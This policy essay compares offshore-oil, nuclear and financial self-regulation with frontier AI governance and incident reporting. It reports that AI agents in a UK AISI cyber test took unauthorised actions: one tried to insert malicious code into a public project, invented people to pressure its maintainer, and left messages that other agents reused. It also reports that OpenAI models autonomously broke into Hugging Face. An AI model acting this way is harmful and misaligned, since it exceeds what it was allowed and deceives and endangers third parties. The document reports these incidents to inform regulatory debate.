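The extra reporting work under the new rule was modest. Operators had reported 411 incidents in 2003 and 2004 combined, and MMS expected up to 351 more a year, mostly injuries, or about 30 a month from the whole industry. Under the old rule, which covered only serious injuries, MMS had received an average of 56 injury reports a year. In a separate voluntary programme, companies had reported an average of 337 lost-workday injuries a year. The old rule had evidently missed many injuries, but companies were willing to share information that the law did not require.

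### The case for confidentiality

People report less when they can be punished for it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew feared such punishment, and the Chemical Safety Board found that BP's Texas City refinery had not encouraged anyone to report bad news. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. It argues that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear that it will expose them to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors.

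The Forum therefore wants to separate voluntary sharing from compulsory reporting. Governments would require reports only of incidents that meet a precise definition, and companies would use voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. A company that had to tell a regulator about any problem it shared with a competitor might tell neither. The Forum also warns that too many minor reports could make serious ones harder to spot, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts.

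These concerns are reasonable, but the industry does not have to hold the data to address them. American pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Offshore companies can report near misses to SafeOCS, a programme run by a federal statistics agency that must protect its sources' identities. Analysts outside the industry can then look for patterns without exposing individual companies.

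Confidentiality can also keep useful data from the people who need it. When the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill conducted its inquiry, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF had a database of 573 offshore blowouts and well releases since 1955, with details of their causes. According to the Commission's staff, only the project's sponsors, including BP's Norwegian company, could use the database.

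Bud's Offshore Energy proposes an independent body with no link to an advocacy organisation. All operators would have to report incidents to it, and it would audit their submissions and name the companies responsible for the more serious incidents. Naming companies might discourage some reports of lesser events in the serious categories, but a death or a blowout is difficult to hide. Near misses need confidentiality more, because often only the company knows about them.

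### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The information-sharing agreement that FMF's members signed in March 2025 covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
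- "capabilities of concern", such as skill in cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary and restricted to member firms. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. This addresses the risk that a company could use a description of a rival's dangerous capability to copy it. FMF also had to design the agreement to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell one another.

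In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported on the first year of information-sharing among its members in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which had supported their efforts to make models safer. FMF had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

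The update gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many vulnerabilities members shared, whether all six contributed, or how quickly a warning from one company led another to fix its model. IOGP and COS publish incomplete figures, but outsiders can compare them with other records, as Bud's Offshore Energy did with the deaths. FMF could publish yearly counts by category without naming a company or describing an attack.

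FMF's executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about frontier risks. FMF publishes information on its website and shares vulnerabilities and threat intelligence through a separate private channel. Individual developers also publish some of what they find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025 on people who had misused its models. These reports are useful, but a company has less reason to be embarrassed by misuse by outsiders than by a failure of its own controls.

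### Compulsory reports on AI incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their use of industry standards and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from a stolen model or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

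New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| Channel | What companies report | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOGP | Deaths, injuries and process safety events (voluntary) | Yearly | Searchable data and accounts of incidents |
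| COS | Serious incidents and completed maintenance (voluntary) | Yearly | Combined results for members |
| FMF | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (voluntary) | None | General descriptions |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Annual report by a state office |
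| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | No routine publication of reports |

These duties give officials information that FMF's private channel does not, but mostly after someone has been harmed. MMS's rules had a similar limit until 2006, when it widened them to cover incidents that could have been serious. FMF's argument about too many reports is weaker in AI, where a handful of companies build the leading models. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found only four incidents of the most serious kind, few enough for a government office to handle.

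### A government test in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the abilities of frontier models before and after release. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

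AISI had made this behaviour more likely, because it had given the agents open internet access and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem by permitted means, but in others agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI could not be certain how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

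Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, involved unauthorised actions. That figure is a poor estimate of the risk elsewhere, partly because the settings were unusual. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had set up, so the runs cannot be treated as 43 independent trials even within the test.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the institute's published account on 6 August. AISI named the models and admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It asked METR for an independent review.

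SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this incident, because nobody was injured and the agent deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mainly on actual harm. FMF's agreement would have allowed, but not required, a developer to share the finding as a capability of concern.

If a developer had run the same test privately and reported the incident only through FMF's channel, five competitors might have learned of it, but the public would have had no account unless the developer chose to publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI did disclose other break-ins by their agents that summer, but each company decided what to examine and how much to tell. In AISI's case, the institute and the code-hosting site GitHub contacted the users the agent had interacted with. The published terms of FMF's agreement include no step for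 warning such users.

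## How voluntary codes became law

API wrote RP 75 after the federal regulator, MMS, suggested it might impose similar requirements. RP 75 stayed voluntary for 17 years, until the Macondo blowout. AI developers are writing their own codes under similar pressure, so it matters what RP 75 achieved while it was voluntary and why it became law only after a disaster.

### From a 1991 notice to a 2010 rule

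MMS asked the Marine Board, a committee of the National Research Council, how to improve the agency's inspections. *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster* (Weaver 2014) recounts that by 1990 the board had answered that more inspections with the existing checklist would not improve safety. The checklist covered hardware, while most accidents involved procedures or human error.

On 2 July 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) published a notice about "safety and environmental management programs", in which each operator would set out its responsibilities, procedures and training. Delimatsis and colleagues treat the notice as the start of a rule-making, but MMS (1994) later described it as an investigation of alternative strategies with an outline of what a plan should contain. The notice was probably closer to a warning than to a draft rule.

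Operators quickly responded to the warning by asking for time to develop the idea and a chance to show they would adopt it voluntarily, according to the Minerals Management Service (MMS, 1997). API asked MMS to wait while it wrote a standard, and MMS agreed and joined the drafting committee. API published the standard, RP 75, in May 1993. MMS thought it described the minimum a prudent operator would do. But the National Commission found that the first edition lacked a key element of process safety management and did not cover drilling rigs, according to a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*.

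MMS then promised not to regulate for two years while it watched how many companies adopted the code. When the two years ended, MMS postponed the decision until mid-1997 because it wanted more information (Minerals Management Service, *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program*). Crow's *New slant on safety* (1996) described the delay as another year for operators to fine-tune their programmes. The code was still voluntary in 2003, when MMS officials reportedly told the industry they saw no need for a mandate.

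By then companies may already have been losing interest. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 per cent of production in federal waters said they had a safety management programme. By 2006 the figure was about 60 per cent.

MMS tried again in May 2006 with *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)*, a request for comments on options ranging from a voluntary partial programme to a compulsory full one. It drew eight comments, according to *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*, the rule MMS proposed in June 2009. The proposal would have made four parts of RP 75 compulsory: hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. MMS received 61 sets of comments on it, and most of them wanted the programme to stay voluntary. The Marine Mammal Commission (2009), a federal body, was among the few commenters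 that supported the proposal.

The proposal was still pending when the Macondo well blew out on 20 April 2010. The Minerals Management Service, by then renamed the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), published the final rule on 15 October. The rule took effect in November and made all of RP 75 compulsory.

### The industry's letter of September 2009

The Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009), whose members did nearly all the exploration and production in the Gulf, made the fullest case against the mandate in a seven-page letter to MMS. API's arguments about the industry's safety record, flexible voluntary programmes and the limits of paper plans come from this letter.

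The two associations' evidence for the safety record was mostly about injuries. The injury rate in federal waters had fallen about 81 per cent, from 3.39 in 1996 to 0.64 in 2008, and oil and gas workers had fewer non-fatal injuries than workers in mining or construction. These figures are weak evidence about the risk of blowouts. The letter also contained more relevant evidence. MMS had supported its proposal with 33 accident investigations, and the associations counted losses of well control in 14 of them. They wrote that they could not see how a compulsory programme would have prevented these events, and that the crews had evacuated safely. They also thought that operators and MMS were already watching well control closely. The letter does not mention the Montara well off Australia, which had been leaking for more than three weeks when they sent it.

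The injury figures also do not show that the voluntary programmes caused the improvement, as the associations claimed they did. Injuries fell while the share of production covered by a programme dropped from 98 to 60 per cent. If the programmes had been the main cause, the improvement would probably have slowed or reversed.

To argue for flexibility, the associations cited a survey of past winners and finalists of an offshore safety award. These companies ran very different programmes and credited their success to committed managers and workers who felt the programme was their own. But a survey of winners and finalists cannot show whether companies with poor records had the same kinds of programme. The associations admitted that some companies were not following good practice, but argued that a mandate would make no difference to them and would "only penalize the good performers". This was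 their weakest point, because 16 years of voluntary effort had failed to reach those companies. In 2009 only 54 per cent of operators had a programme, and some of those programmes did not include all of RP 75.

Their complaint about MMS's drafting was stronger. MMS had rewritten parts of RP 75 for the proposed rule, so companies with working programmes would have had to revise those programmes to match the new wording. MMS largely met this objection in the final rule by adopting the original text, although it also added requirements.

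The doubt about paper plans has held up best, since auditors later found many written procedures that workers did not follow. The remedy is to check what happens offshore, but the industry also resisted some of those checks. Morrison (2009), a BP vice-president, asked MMS to drop the requirements to notify the agency before an audit and to send it a separate report afterwards. BP would have let officials see its audit reports during inspections or on request. The two associations also wanted MMS to leave out mobile drilling rigs, because operators hired them and did not own or run them. They wrote that a safety management plan for such a rig would not "serve any useful purpose", seven months before the Deepwater Horizon, a hired mobile rig, exploded.

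The proposed rule might not have prevented the blowout. BP told MMS that its own management system already included every element of the proposal. MMS assumed much the same of all the largest operators, so it estimated that they would have no set-up costs. It expected a small operator without a programme to spend about $147,000 to create one and $80,000 a year to maintain it. The proposed rule was therefore mainly a way to reach smaller companies. At Macondo, the lack of federal rules on cementing and pressure tests probably mattered more than the long delay in requiring safety management programmes.

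A week after the explosion, API defended the letter. In *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, Van Ryan (2010) denied that the industry had tried to stop new safety rules and noted that one of its three suggestions was to adopt RP 75 as the model. That was accurate, but another was to suspend the rule-making and keep the programme voluntary.

### How RP 75 delayed the rule and then shaped it

In the 1990s, the voluntary code, RP 75, gave MMS a reason to put off a mandate, because officials could ask for more time to see whether the code was working. Adoption was highest while MMS was still deciding and lower once a mandate seemed less likely. Mergers and the arrival of small operators might explain part of the decline, but the decline is what one would expect if companies had adopted the code partly to avoid a mandate.

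API was only one cause of the delay. According to Weaver, sceptical political appointees also blocked MMS's efforts, and the agency's budget shrank as deepwater drilling grew. In that condition, MMS might have achieved little with a mandate in 1993. In 2009 it issued 2,298 citations for violations, but investigators later found documented follow-up inspections for only 50 of them.

RP 75 made it easy to impose a mandate after the blowout. In the 2009 letter, the associations had suggested adding one paragraph to an existing regulation, saying that every operator "must have" a programme in accordance with RP 75. BP had proposed nearly identical wording. The industry failed to prevent a rule, but the final version was closer to the associations' suggestion than to MMS's draft. It also added duties on contractors, audits and record-keeping.

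The rule came quickly partly because the text was ready, and partly because the Minerals Management Service had already proposed a rule and collected comments. The government had not taken those steps for a companion drilling rule, which covered cementing and blowout preventers. It put that rule into force on 14 October and took comments afterwards.

API's own committees also moved faster after the disaster, though much of what they and the rest of the industry did next was technically possible before April 2010. Hopkins (2015), in *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*, told Congress that API had published more than 100 new and revised exploration and production standards since 2010. API issued one of these, a guide to sealing off oil and gas zones during well construction, as a recommended practice in May 2010, then revised it and upgraded it to a standard that December.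 The industry also set up two companies in 2010 to cap wells that blow out.

### Offshore rules since 2010

When BOEMRE prepared the next revision of its rule, it noted that the National Commission had called RP 75 "a reasonable starting point" that needed updating. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar, Bromwich Announce Proposed Rule to Further Strengthen Workplace Safety* (2011) set out the proposed additions. The final rule, issued in 2013, gave workers a larger role and required independent auditors.

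Rules on equipment have since changed with the party in power. In 2016, BSEE tightened its requirements for blowout preventers and well control. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018) revised or removed parts of the rules on production safety equipment that the agency considered "unnecessary burdens". In 2019, BSEE relaxed parts of the 2016 rule, and in 2023 it tightened some of them again, for example by requiring companies to send data on equipment failures directly to the government.

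The safety management rule has been more stable. It survived both Trump administrations' efforts to reduce regulation and the 2026 merger that absorbed BSEE. This may be because it leaves companies so much discretion that few think it is worth fighting.

### Britain and Norway

Long before the United States did, Britain and Norway required offshore companies to show that they were controlling their risks, but they too acted after disasters. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized in the Norwegian North Sea and killed 123 people. Norwegian regulations of 1985 required each company to run a system to control its own compliance. Britain introduced regulations in 1992, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

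Those regulations require a "safety case". The operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident on its installation, describes its controls, and argues that they make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. The installation cannot operate until the regulator has examined and accepted the argument. Inspectors later check that the company is doing what it described. Norway supervises the companies' own systems without relying on a single document of this kind.

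American officials knew about Piper Alpha when they published their notice in 1991, but the US government waited to act until there was a disaster in its own waters, almost two decades after Britain had acted.

A Shell executive told the National Commission that a safety case regime needs a "competent and nimble" regulator, and Weaver concluded that the American one did not yet meet that standard. Before the blowout, some operators had sought out MMS engineers who would approve their requests. The regulator's independence matters too. Norway's safety regulator was then part of the labour ministry, whereas MMS also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue.

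Australia had a safety case regime when the Montara well blew out in 2009, but a different government body was responsible for overseeing the well itself. That makes the accident weaker evidence against safety cases, though it shows how much a regime's effectiveness depends on what it covers.

### Why European death rates were lower

*Lessons Learned*, the part of the National Commission's report that covers the industry and its regulators, reports a more than fourfold gap between American and European offshore death rates from 2004 to 2009. The comparison used figures from drilling contractors, IOGP and a forum of national regulators. The regulators' figures covered only 2007 to 2009 and, for Europe, included only Britain, Norway and the Netherlands.

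The Commission attributed the gap to "differing cultures and regulatory systems". Weaver summarises this as a finding about regulatory systems alone, a stronger claim than the figures can support.

Regulation was only one of many differences between the Gulf and the North Sea. The Gulf had thousands of platforms, many small and in shallow water, while the North Sea had fewer, larger installations. The Gulf also had small operators with no European business, which could account for part of the gap. Trade unions were stronger in Norway.

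A better test would compare British death rates before and after 1992 with American rates for similar work over the same years. That comparison could still overstate the law's effect, because Piper Alpha probably made British companies more careful regardless of what the law required. The existing figures do show that oil can be produced at sea with a lower death rate than the Gulf's.

### AI laws passed before a catastrophe

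Some governments have already made rules for frontier AI without waiting for a disaster. The main European and American ones are:

| Law | Adopted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties on general-purpose models) | 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
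| California SB 813 (independent verifiers) | September 2026 | Enacted |
| California AB 1405 (register of AI auditors) | September 2026 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 |

Illinois has a frontier AI law too, but Congress has passed none.

California's route resembles the history of RP 75 in that the industry's voluntary work gave lawmakers something to build on. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A year later, SB 53, a less strict bill, relied more on the safety frameworks that developers had begun to write for themselves in 2023.

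California went from the first voluntary AI safety frameworks to a binding law, SB 53, in less than three years, without a fatal accident to prompt it. RP 75, the offshore oil industry's voluntary standard, took 17 years to become binding. The content of SB 53 is less of an improvement on the offshore rule, since neither specifies how low a company must keep its risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

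In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported that someone had broken into its systems. A week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and the models broke in without human direction. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had acted autonomously (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed that unauthorised message boards had played a central part (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

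There are no reports of deaths or injuries, so the incident is closer to a near miss than to Macondo. But according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had wanted to speed up testing. If that is right, managers accepted a danger to save time, as they did at Macondo.

The first response was the Joint Commitment, a voluntary agreement with no legal force that six companies signed ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. Congress remained deadlocked, and none of the several bills introduced since July has become law.

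Lawyers acted before legislators did. The plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law on unauthorised computer access, and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. A win would give every developer a financial reason to contain its tests better. But it would come only after the damage, and a lawsuit can do little about harm larger than a company can pay for.

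The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had not named the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which could give some voluntary promises legal weight, since a company that advertises a safeguard and does not apply it may be deceiving its customers. This would not help with dangers that a company has made no promises about.

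The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the wider concern about losing control of AI by proposing a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to his office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. There is good reason to seek international agreement first, because developers can move their work between countries. But MMS also postponed a rule to build consensus, and Britain set up its own offshore regime without waiting for consensus.

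### How closely AI has followed the oil pattern

| Step | Offshore safety management | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government signals that it may regulate | MMS notice, 1991 | SB 1047 in California, 2024; draft White House order, 2026 |
| Industry writes its own code | RP 75, 1993 | Developers' frameworks, from 2023; SAFA planned |
| Government relies on voluntary action | 1993 to 2010 | White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 |
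| First binding rule | October 2010, after the blowout | SB 53, in force from January 2026 |
| Federal rule | October 2010 | None |

The federal government is roughly where MMS was in the mid-1990s, with a voluntary scheme and a promise that law might follow. California and the EU have already passed laws, which also affect companies elsewhere because the leading developers sell their models in both places.

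Voluntary adoption has also weakened in AI. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training less than three years after making it. Offshore operators took longer to abandon RP 75, and did so after the threat of regulation had faded, whereas Anthropic blamed competition. In both cases, nobody outside the companies could hold them to their earlier position.

After an AI disaster, Congress would find it harder to choose a text to adopt than the Interior Department did in 2010. Interior had one offshore code, which the whole industry knew, while AI has several company frameworks, an EU code and competing bills. If SAFA opens in 2027 and publishes a single standard, it could become the obvious text to adopt in a hurry, along with any weaknesses it has. Legislators who want something different would do well to draft and debate it beforehand, as MMS had done with its proposed rule.

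### Waiting when the harm is permanent

The Macondo blowout killed eleven men, but the Gulf kept producing oil, and the government could still write rules to protect other crews. Waiting for a disaster before making law is tolerable only if the industry and its regulators get a second chance afterward.

Suppose that an industry has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year without a rule and a 1 per cent chance with one. Over 19 years, the time from the 1991 notice to the 2010 rule, the chances of at least one disaster are

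1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 32 per cent without the rule, and

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17 per cent with it.

Waiting therefore adds about 15 percentage points to the risk. If society can recover, a disaster in year five would at least prompt the rule and halve the danger for the remaining 14 years. But if the harm is permanent and large enough, as with an AI system that escapes human control for good, society may have no later chance to apply the lesson.

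The calculation depends largely on whether the rule works. If it only lowers the yearly risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent, waiting adds little more than one percentage point of risk, and the rule could easily do more harm than that. Opponents of early AI laws can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows which requirements reduce the risk. A poor law could also slow careful developers while careless ones elsewhere carry on, or delay medical and scientific benefits. Such delays can also do permanent harm, since some patients may die before a treatment arrives.

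But governments can amend a bad rule, as BSEE did repeatedly between 2016 and 2023, while some accidents are irreversible. Legislators could also pass a law that takes effect automatically after a defined warning, such as a model breaking out of a test and into another organisation's systems, instead of imposing a full set of rules now or waiting until people die. The Hugging Face incident would have triggered such a law.

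## What effective industry self-policing has required

Companies can start inspecting one another before a law requires it. American nuclear power companies have done so since 1979, through an organisation that the National Commission on the Macondo blowout recommended as a model for offshore oil. American stockbrokers belong to a private body that can fine them or put them out of business. A government regulator backs each arrangement, and companies find both very hard to leave.

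### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is a non-profit that does no lobbying. Utility chief executives hold most of its board seats.

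*Lessons Learned* describes how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. It inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review the report. They also watched operators do simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

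INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Every November, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, up to half got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 was supposed to lead to a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

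Insurance added financial pressure, which helped make INPO membership close to compulsory in practice, though it was legally voluntary. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, covers damage, decontamination and lost power at members' plants. It could see INPO's grades and charged well-graded sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have put its cover at risk, though no utility had tried.

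The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had about 400 employees and matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. At that rate, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue would have covered three reactors.

INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them itself and can shut them down. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), by former INPO head Ellis, says the NRC's role was to enforce minimum compliance and INPO's was to promote excellence. It also attributes INPO's success to a shared crisis, a strong leader in Bill Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that every utility had to join.

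Shared liability may also have helped. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring each other, and that this led them to create INPO. But the contribution was then only $5 million per reactor, so the fear that a second accident would close everyone's plants was probably a stronger motive.

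Since the 1980s, American nuclear plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the Commission reported a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. Nobody can say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, plants earn more when they run reliably, and every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. There have also been failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. INPO and NRC inspections had both missed the damage.

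### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The Commission's main evidence of INPO's power is the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) found declining performance at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in December 1984 and told the utility's two top executives. A year later it gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met both executives privately in April 1986 after operators had mishandled the control rods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent its own warnings that year. In October 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4.

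On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company later let INPO see its internal interviews, but only after Pate had argued at length with a senior executive. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

The Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's letter attributes it to a report to the NRC by six engineers. The company had hired them from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and they reported the operators' conduct after complaining to managers without result. By then INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run. The plant had also kept operating for over a year after getting a 5, the lowest grade, so in the 1980s that grade did not stop a reactor by itself.

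INPO had much more influence after the plant closed. Pate briefed a committee of the company's board in August 1987, and INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's senior management. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, writing that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

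The regulator punished the company too, with a fine. In a letter, the NRC (1988) confirmed that the fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility. In a later assessment, it wrote that the company had produced a full response only after "considerable prodding" by the NRC and other outside organisations.

The case shows that a private inspector can help remove a company's leaders. But for more than two years INPO sent its warnings mainly to the executives who were ignoring them. Pate's chronology lists no briefing of the board before the shutdown. An AI body could avoid that delay by sending every bad grade to the full board and the regulator at once.

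### Secrecy and other criticisms of INPO

INPO shows its reports only to utility chief executives and site managers, and removes the plant's name from any lesson it shares with the rest of the industry. In 1986, people who lived near Peach Bottom could not have learned from INPO that their plant had the worst possible grade.

In 1984 campaigners at the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had given it, and the case lasted eight years. According to the Justice Department, a district court first ruled that disclosure would make it harder for the NRC to get such information. In 1992 a federal appeals court held in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Buckley, 1992) that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily, as long as the company would not normally publish it. ELR's *Critical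 Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that the reports contained candid comments from plant employees. Those employees might have said less if they had expected publication.

That is a good reason to keep interviews confidential, but a weaker reason to keep grades secret. INPO could publish each site's grade and keep the evidence private. Critics would likely object that inspectors would then hesitate to give bad grades and companies would fight every one. As a compromise, INPO could publish only the worst grades, 4 and 5, or only those that a plant had failed to improve within a year.

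The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Offshore auditors have the same problem, although a utility cannot replace INPO with a more lenient inspector.

### FINRA

For AI, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis chose a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the American public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. It has more than 3,000 member firms and spends over $1 billion a year, most of it from the industry.

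FINRA writes rules, examines firms and brings disciplinary cases. A hearing panel decides each contested case, and the loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, and finally to a court. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. Expulsion normally ends a firm's business with the public, so even a large brokerage has a strong reason to comply.

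The SEC supervises FINRA closely, at least formally. Most new FINRA rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can change existing rules and overturn penalties. A majority of FINRA members therefore cannot weaken a rule on their own, whereas a majority of an API committee might.

Investors' advocates think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. The most damaging example is Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history alongside a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor had examined for years. He had also held senior positions at the predecessor. A review commissioned by FINRA's board in 2009 found that examiners had missed chances to investigate, although the fraud was in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC, which did have authority over that business, also missed the fraud despite several detailed warnings. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office,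 which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had paid little or no attention to some aspects of FINRA's operations, including its governance and executive pay.

Some brokerages complain that FINRA has a government agency's power without its accountability. In 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed, ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably had no right to put a company out of business by itself. An AI body with similar powers would need a government agency able to review its decisions quickly.

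### Voluntary programmes without penalties

The chemical industry tried self-policing with much weaker penalties. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on health, safety and the environment. The American trade association required its members to follow the codes and could expel those that ignored them, but in practice it relied on pressure from other executives at industry meetings.

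In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies in the programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggests they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme can attract companies that want a good reputation without making the effort to earn it.

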